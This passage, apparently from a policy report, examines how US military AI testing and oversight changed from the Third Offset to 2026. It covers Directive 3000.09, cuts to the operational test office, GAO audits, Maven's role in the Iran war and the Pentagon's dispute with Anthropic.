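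Pursuing a decisive advantage risks war as well as lower testing standards. States that feared a rival would gain such an advantage have sometimes started a war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's AI program now, since both have nuclear weapons and superintelligence is still hypothetical. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

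### When rivals chose limits

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes responded to danger by limiting their competition. After the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In September 1971 they promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other at once of accidents that might cause a war. This is the clearest Cold War example of rivals treating each other's safety standards as a shared concern, though neither could inspect the other's safeguards.

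The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited missile defenses to reduce the incentive to race. If one side builds a defense, the other needs more missiles, or new kinds, to be sure that some get through. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and they reduced this to one site each in 1974. Both accepted that they would remain vulnerable, so neither had to hurry to overcome a national shield. But both kept adding warheads to their missiles, so the treaty slowed only part of the competition. Russia announced Burevestnik 16 years after the United States withdrew from the treaty, which is consistent with the idea that missile defenses encourage new weapons but doesn't prove that Russia would have held back if the treaty had survived.

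The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces in 1972, and neither expected to gain a decisive lead. The treaty they signed that year is therefore a doubtful guide to how a government that still expects such a lead would act. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing IIs that had frightened Soviet leaders most, and to let inspectors verify the elimination.

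American restraint did not always make the Soviet Union more careful. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty included no inspections that could have shown otherwise.

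The main agreement between the United States and China on AI is a short, nonbinding statement from November 16, 2024, with no means of verification. In it, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudent development of military AI. Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries, including the United States, in endorsing a broader set of principles for military AI at a conference in Seoul.

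Both countries give up little by keeping this promise, since neither has shown much interest in letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that every nuclear power would respect the same limit, and Russia was not part of the statement. The two presidents did not address AI in early-warning systems. Petrov could discount his alarm partly because he knew the satellites were new and faulty. An officer who received a similar alarm from an AI model would satisfy the 2024 statement by making the decision himself, even if nobody had told him how often the model was wrong.

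## Military AI from the Third Offset to 2026

American officials have pursued military superiority through AI in two different ways. From 2014 to 2024, Robert Work and his successors tried to speed up adoption while writing rules for testing and reviewing autonomous weapons. Since 2025, Hegseth has tried to speed up adoption partly by removing rules and reviewers. Officials in both periods wanted a decisive lead, which suggests that this goal alone does not determine how much unverified AI behavior they accept.

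### Warnings during the Third Offset

By the end of 2015, Work had described five uses for AI and autonomy. Learning machines would handle threats too fast for people, such as cyberattacks and missile salvos. Other systems would help people make decisions, as the F-35's helmet does by combining data from several sensors into one picture. Soldiers would carry electronics that assisted them in combat, crewed aircraft would work with drones, and guided weapons would share data and keep working when an enemy jammed their satellite navigation. One testing standard could hardly suit both a helmet display and an automatic missile defense, because a pilot may have time to notice a fault in the display, while people may not have time to notice one in the missile defense.

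In June 2016 the Defense Science Board, the panel that had reviewed Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns, published a study of autonomy. The board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems faster, but warned that existing test methods were poorly suited to software that learns. Testers usually assume that a system will not change after testing, but a learning system can. The board wanted testing to continue as long as such a system was in use.

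JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, was more pessimistic in January 2017. It found deep neural networks weak in many of the qualities engineers expect of dependable software, including reliability, accountability and ease of debugging. JASON doubted that existing methods could verify such systems and called this a potential roadblock to using them, particularly in lethal weapons. Parnas had raised much the same objection to the rule-based AI of 1985.

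### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, two years before the Third Offset. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined them as weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. Its stated aim was to minimize failures, whether from human error, coding mistakes or enemy interference, that could lead to unintended attacks.

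The current version of the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must show that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If they change the software after operational testing, they must check that the safety features still work and test any new operating state. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks could have to test it almost continuously.

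Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle alone. Patriot, for example, would usually be exempt.

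The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and CNN pointed out in 2026 that it leaves the word "appropriate" open to interpretation.

The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It added ethical principles, along with a flowchart and a working group to help officials make the decisions. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told the publication that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

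In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by August 2023 another official said the reviews had started but the details were classified. The directive is limited evidence of caution, because officials give up little when they adopt a strict rule that applies to none of their current weapons. A case in which reviewers held back a weapon that officials urgently wanted would be much better evidence, but it would probably remain secret.

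### Hurrying before 2025

In April 2017, three months after the JASON report, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven without waiting for better test methods. The project used AI to find objects in drone video, and by the end of the year its first algorithms were helping analysts in the field. Mistakes were easier to tolerate there than in a weapon, because analysts could look at the video themselves. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested, and the Pentagon found other suppliers.

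In February 2020, during President Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliable systems must have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives, and governable systems must let people disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon's later Responsible AI program, which put the principles into practice, was also meant to speed adoption by giving users reasons to trust the systems, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026.

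Replicator, in effect an offset strategy, was more ambitious. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By most accounts, the program had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline. Problems with the Switchblade drone suggest that some of these systems were not tested enough against jamming.

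Officials hurried in this period too, and sometimes fielded systems with serious faults, but they did not dismantle the bodies that might have objected. In fiscal 2024, the operational test office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more fast-track programs, according to Military Times.

### The test office after May 2025

Hegseth's May 2025 order to the operational test office was the clearest break with that approach. He cut the office's authorized civilian posts, 106 of which were filled, from 126 to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He also ended its contractor support within seven days.

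GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office still had only 45 posts in January 2026. Its oversight list had also shrunk, but there were almost four programs for each authorized post, up from about two before the cut. The office had restored its cyber unit to 9 of its original 10 posts, but its land warfare unit had only 5 of its original 19.

Two directorates disappeared, including one responsible for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Staff told the auditors that they now covered more programs, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That lack of expertise matters for cheap drones because jamming is one of the main ways to defeat them.

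The reorganization also reduced the office's standing. Its senior civilian deputies ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them when they disagreed with the officers who bought weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO as finding that these posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Hegseth eliminated the posts, and lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' duties in addition to their own. This is better evidence than political speeches of how people who object lose standing, although GAO did not report that Hegseth was punishing anyone for a test result.

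Hegseth said he was removing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The law still requires the same operational tests, but fewer people now check whether the services meet that requirement. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. Congress asked the office to explain the effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but by May the office had not done so.

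### What the October audit found

Unlike the operational test office, which evaluates weapons of every kind, the Responsible AI program covered by GAO's October audit deals only with AI. The division that runs the program had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the Pentagon restructured the AI office.

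The armed services and defense agencies also act as safeguards because they oversee their own systems, but the division is supposed to give them guidance. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and officials thought that number was too low. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

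GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI system each. The systems included tools for recognizing targets and defeating camouflage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI. Four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. But nine of the ten had set up an oversight body or begun to do so.

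The ten cases GAO chose are too few to give a precise estimate for all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, which it did not, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

The respondents also described obstacles unrelated to risk tolerance. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

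Some of the neglect began before Hegseth took office. The council that coordinates Responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and did not resume until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. In 2023 GAO had called for guidance on buying AI, and nearly two years later part of it was still in draft. GAO surveyed the ten systems between June and August 2025, so the survey can't measure the effects of Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy.

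The change most clearly attributable to the new leadership came in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved its AI office, including the Responsible AI Division, under the under secretary for research and engineering. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the office's acting deputy chief said this would let it move "much more quickly". But the division now answers to Emil Michael, whom Hegseth told to set up the board that waives rules. Congress ended a similar arrangement for operational testing in 1983.

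### Deadlines, a missing revision and a new command

Even with barriers removed, the Pentagon missed Hegseth's July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, as Kane and Chaudhry pointed out. Outsiders can't tell whether engineers wanted more tests or the projects had ordinary trouble with money, data or contracts. If the trouble was ordinary, testing was probably not the main obstacle even before the barriers were removed.

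The Pentagon also appears to have missed the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) urged officials to keep most of the existing definitions. No revised text was publicly known by early December, so there was no public evidence that the 2023 testing and review rules had changed.

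Trump's order leaves unclear whether the new rules should be stricter. He asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean better control over what a model does or fewer restrictions from its maker. EPIC, a privacy group, criticized the memorandum as a whole in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), while Rocco welcomed it as an overdue update in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

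On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth named the project to create it after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English archers defeated a larger French army. The battle is a classic example of an offset, in which a new technology makes up for smaller numbers.

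An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 set a deadline of January 7, 2027, for nominating the commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and October 1, 2027, for reaching an initial operating capability. Staff were to consult Congress by the end of December about giving the command authority to buy weapons. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate powers he already has. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports no milestone for testing, which is not alarming in a one-page memo. The risk will depend on whether a command that buys, operates and promotes drones also decides when they have passed their tests.

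### Maven and the school in Minab

By 2026 Maven had grown from a tool for labeling drone video into the Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir. According to the Brennan Center, the system combines information from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media to pick out people and objects of interest, and it includes Anthropic's Claude. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, which began on February 28.

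One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

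Outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because CIA officers had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to catch such mistakes were also wrong. If something similar happened at Minab, a better-trained model might have made no difference.

AI could still have contributed by increasing the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Suppose that 1 percent of target records are out of date and reviewers catch nine in ten of those. A force that strikes 1,000 targets will then hit one wrong place on average, while a force that strikes 100 has only about a one in ten chance of doing so. If having less time also makes reviewers less careful, the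 force will hit more wrong places. A state can therefore accept more accidental harm by striking more targets with an equally accurate system, just as it can by building more warheads.

Directive 3000.09's senior review would probably not cover this kind of risk. When Maven suggests a target and a person selects it, the weapon used is at most semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from the review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Testers could then examine the people, the data and the software together, at the pace of a real campaign. A trial that included some outdated records might reveal how often reviewers miss them, which a test of image recognition alone would not.

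Serious accidental harm occurred at Minab in a war in which AI sped up targeting, but the Pentagon has not yet published its findings, and the evidence so far does not show that weaker testing caused the harm. The Pentagon had also cut its work on protecting civilians before the war, and those cuts might have mattered more than any test of Maven.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also limit how the military uses their AI through their supply contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to remove its limits, and the company refused. In response, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense systems. The Arms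 Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's measures "unprecedented coercive actions".

The Pentagon said that it had no plans for unlawful surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces conduct operations. Elected leaders answer to voters for military policy, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not restrict a system during a war. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. It was willing to support most other military uses.

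Part of the disagreement was about whether a model's maker may refuse certain customers or uses, a question that would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable. But trials could help settle the argument about reliability. A usage limit is a crude substitute for a test result because it rules out a whole category of uses, including any in which the model would perform well. But if the Pentagon removes the limit while also cutting the testers who could find out where the model fails, fewer safeguards remain.

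Google's departure from Maven in 2018 is a partial precedent for the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon treated Google as a supplier it could replace, but in 2026 it penalized Anthropic. Google had wanted to leave, while Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms and already had a model running on classified networks. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the dispute was widely seen as the reason Trump told agencies in June to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use. The legal question remained open in October, when Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation.

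### Faster procedure or lower standards

Several of the changes since 2025 could save time without reducing what anyone knows about a weapon. In November 2026, for example, Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). If the guidance only removes duplicate signatures, officials will know as much about the weapons they approve as they did before.

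| Change | Faster procedure | Lower standards |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the operational test office | Fewer reviews to wait for | Strong evidence: less independent checking of required tests |
| Board that can waive rules | Could remove duplicate paperwork | Possible, depending on which tests it waives |
| New models within 30 days | Speeds up contracts and installation | Likely if adequate tests take longer than a month |
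| "Any lawful use" contracts | Avoids negotiation over each use | Possible if no test replaces the company's limit |
| Unfilled Responsible AI posts | Saves little time | Moderate evidence: less guidance and follow-up |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | One headquarters in place of many | No evidence yet |

The public evidence of lower standards is therefore mainly about the people who check AI systems, and there is much less about the tests themselves. To tell whether testing had weakened, researchers would need to know how many trials similar systems received before and after May 2025, how realistic the trials were and how often officials waived them. The Pentagon has published no such comparison, and the operational test office removed its public reports in August 2026.

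### Rival explanations for the change

Framing alone is a weak explanation for the risks states accept. Robert Work sought overmatch through AI and Hicks promised to counter China's numbers with autonomous systems, yet both left the independent reviewers in place. The language has since become more extreme, which could support the framing explanation. Work expected leads to be temporary, while Hegseth described a race and told officials to act as if they were at war. By October 2026, Soldier Systems (2026) had published an announcement from a "Super Intelligence Office", possibly the AI office under a new name, whose mission was an "SI-First" military. But according to the announcement, existing programs would continue uninterrupted, which suggests that a new label can leave the programs unchanged.

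The pace of commercial releases explains more of the pressure on schedules. The Maven team built its early algorithms for a narrow military task, while the Pentagon now buys general models that companies replace every few months. Any government that wanted current models would have to shorten its trials or approve each new version more efficiently. But frequent releases create more versions to check, which is a reason to hire testers, so their pace does not explain why Hegseth dismissed so many testers.

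The cuts to the test office came nine months before the war in Iran, and the AI strategy came seven weeks before it, so wartime need can't explain either one, though it can explain why commanders used Maven so heavily in that war. Officials were also thinking about Ukraine and a possible war over Taiwan, but Hicks had already faced both dangers when she announced Replicator.

Better models explain at most part of the Pentagon's decision to relax its rules. A model that makes fewer mistakes and saves more work may be worth using after less testing than an older one needed, which gives officials a legitimate reason to accept some risks they would have refused in 2017. But the Pentagon did not relax its rules mainly for tasks where trials had shown improvement. Hegseth set the same 30-day target for every kind of work, and the test office cuts also affected ships, vehicles and other weapons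 that contain little AI.

The breadth of those cuts suggests that the change in leadership was a cause, since Hegseth applied his belief that delay endangers soldiers well beyond AI. Trump matters less to this explanation, because the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI during his first term. The change in leadership also can't explain why the council stopped meeting in 2024 or why officials had left the guidance in draft.

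The effects of leadership and of framing AI as a race are hard to separate completely. A secretary who already distrusts reviewers will find talk of a race useful, and a president who believes in the race may choose such a secretary. A change of secretary would be a better test. If Hegseth's successor also promises AI dominance but restores the test office, the framing probably mattered less than Hegseth's leadership.
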